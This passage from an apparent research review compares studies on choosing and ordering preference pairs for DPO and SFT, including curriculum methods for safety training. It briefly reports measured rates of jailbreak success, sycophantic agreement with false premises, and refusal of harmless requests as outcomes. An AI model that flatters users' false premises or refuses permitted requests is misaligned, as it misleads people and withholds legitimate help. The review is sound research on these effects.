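SFT doesn't use the rejected answer, so it gives the model no direct information about the small difference that made the chosen one better. When both answers in a value-type pair are thoughtful, that difference may be all the model is supposed to learn from the pair.

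Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026) by isolating difficulty from other factors. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth, and called a pair hard if the oracle gave its two answers similar scores. They found that easier pairs consistently led to better results, especially for smaller models. This held for reward models, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, even when they added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. An oracle makes sense for questions with an agreed answer, but the result is harder to apply to contested moral questions, where raters may disagree about which answer deserves the higher score.

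| Work | A pair is hard if ... | Recommended use of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | models trained on the rest of the dataset have a high loss on it | train on the easiest 50% or so |
| Qi and colleagues | a separate, already trained model has a low or negative margin on it | train on the hardest 10% to 15% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | a judge gives its answers similar ratings | DPO on clear pairs, SFT on close ones |
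| Wibisono and colleagues | an oracle gives its answers similar scores | train on the easiest 20% |

Studies define difficulty differently, which explains some of the conflict. Judges' ratings hardly predict validation loss or implicit margins, so a pair can be hard by one measure and easy by another. Wibisono and colleagues could be right that pairs with clear differences in quality teach the most, and Qi and colleagues could also be right that models benefit from pairs with low implicit margins.

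That doesn't resolve the conflict between Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, who both rank pairs by the same kind of margin. One remaining difference is which model's margin they use. In Selective DPO, the scoring models learn from the same dataset, so a very hard pair is one that conflicts with the rest of that dataset. For Qi and colleagues, a hard pair is one that conflicts with what another model learned from other data. Such a pair might still agree with the rest of the new dataset and teach the model something useful. But Qi and colleagues also argue that pairs that are hard for one model are generally hard for all, and if they are right, this explanation fails.

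Their direct comparison with Selective DPO is also inconclusive. They describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with large margins and low uncertainty in a reward model, which isn't the procedure Gao and colleagues published. They also kept only 10% of the pairs for every method, while Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs makes the model worse. A fair test would train copies of one model on the easiest, the hardest and a random 10% of one dataset, then repeat this with 50%, using both rankings. For now, the evidence favours easy pairs for DPO on models of this size, but it isn't strong enough to call hard pairs harmful in general.

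### Changing the order and keeping the pairs

Kumar and colleagues give the best evidence on reordering, because they measured both how models behaved and how the models ranked pairs of answers. They started with three models that others had stripped of safety training, and taught them to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They counted a pair as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one.

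The researchers used unusually clean training data, keeping only 12% of the original 92,840 pairs. They removed pairs in which the chosen answer was unsafe or the rejected answer was safe. In one of the two source datasets, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, and in the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe.

They compared five ways of presenting the pairs, with three random seeds each. In the table, unfamiliar prompts come from three safety benchmarks that differ from the training data, and each rate is an average over the benchmarks.

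| Method | Held-out pairs ranked correctly, Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts, Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (ordinary DPO) | 86.1% | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 86.3% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Pool that grows from easy to hard | 86.0% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Three stages from easy to hard, with a new reference model for each | 89.2% | 34.1% | 19.1% |
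| Three stages, with a growing pool in each | 88.8% | 13.3% | 9.9% |

The five methods are within about three points of each other on held-out pairs for every model, but they differ much more on unfamiliar prompts. Held-out accuracy also doesn't reliably show which methods do better on those prompts. For Qwen, the growing pool had the lowest held-out accuracy, yet it halved the rate of harmful answers compared with ordinary DPO. The pattern was broadly the same for deliberate attempts to get around the models' refusals, which, averaged over five kinds of attempt, succeeded 37.4% of the time after ordinary DPO and 20.9% after the method in the last row.

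Simply sorting the pairs accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points by which the best method improved on ordinary DPO. The growing pool does more than sort. After a fraction s of training, it contains the easiest √s of the pairs, so it holds half of them after a quarter of the run. Let d be a pair's place in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when s = d². If the method draws each batch at random from the pool, the pair's expected number of appearances, relative to random order, is

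∫ ds/√s, from s = d² to s = 1, which equals 2(1 − d)

The easiest pairs therefore appear twice as often as in random order, while the hardest tenth appears a tenth as often. In effect, the growing pool removes most of the hardest pairs. This may explain why it works better than sorting and why it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that excluding examples matters more than ordering them.

The best method complicates this account. It uses a growing pool within each stage, so the hardest third of the pairs still gets a third of the training. Each new reference model also resets every margin to zero and lets the trained model move further from where it began. These resets can't be the whole explanation, because new reference models without a growing pool helped Qwen very little.

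The improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. For categories that made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the best method reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5%. For more common categories, it reduced them from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters. The improvement came with a drop of 0.9 to 3.0 points on a test of general knowledge.

Kumar and colleagues also removed pairs at random from every level of difficulty. With 75% of the pairs, their method still produced fewer harmful answers than ordinary DPO on the full dataset. With 50%, Llama remained safer than with ordinary DPO, but Qwen gave harmful answers to 46% of the unfamiliar prompts, up from 4% when the method used every pair. Qwen's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell only from 89.6% to 84.4%. These were single runs, but they suggest that ranking accuracy can be a poor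 measure of how removing data affects a model's safety.

### Win rates, skills and values

Most of the experiments on removing pairs measured win rates on general prompts, scores on skill tests, or rankings of prewritten answers. These measures probably wouldn't reveal the loss of a rare value. If Selective DPO discarded 20 pairs about respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would probably stay the same.

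Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, used a broader set of measurements, though they studied SFT examples and not preference pairs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of a dataset of about 300,000 instructions and answers, each subset containing 10% of the tokens. They chose one subset to favour examples on which the model had a high loss (a measure of difficulty), another to favour examples with high quality ratings, and a third at random.

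| Selection | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sycophantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |

Sycophantic errors are cases where the model agrees with a user's false premise or leading opinion. The models trained on high-loss and high-quality examples differ by less than a point on the task score, but their refusal rates on harmful requests differ by more than eight points. A developer who looked only at the task score would have missed the difference in refusals.

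Zeng and colleagues argue that the content of the selected data predicts these changes. This fits the sycophancy results well, since answers that agree with the user's premise were 31% more common in the high-loss subset than in the full collection. The argument fits the refusal results less well, because signs of refusal were 25% more common in the high-loss subset, yet the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on random examples. The paper reports variation between random seeds for the task scores but not for the behaviours, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

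This work includes almost no tests of how well models retain the preferences they learn. Kim and colleagues measured how much general skill a model loses during preference training, not how well the trained preferences last afterwards. None of these studies reports fine-tuning the finished models on unrelated data to see which preferences remain, so it is unknown whether a model trained only on easy pairs would keep its preferences longer than one trained on all pairs.
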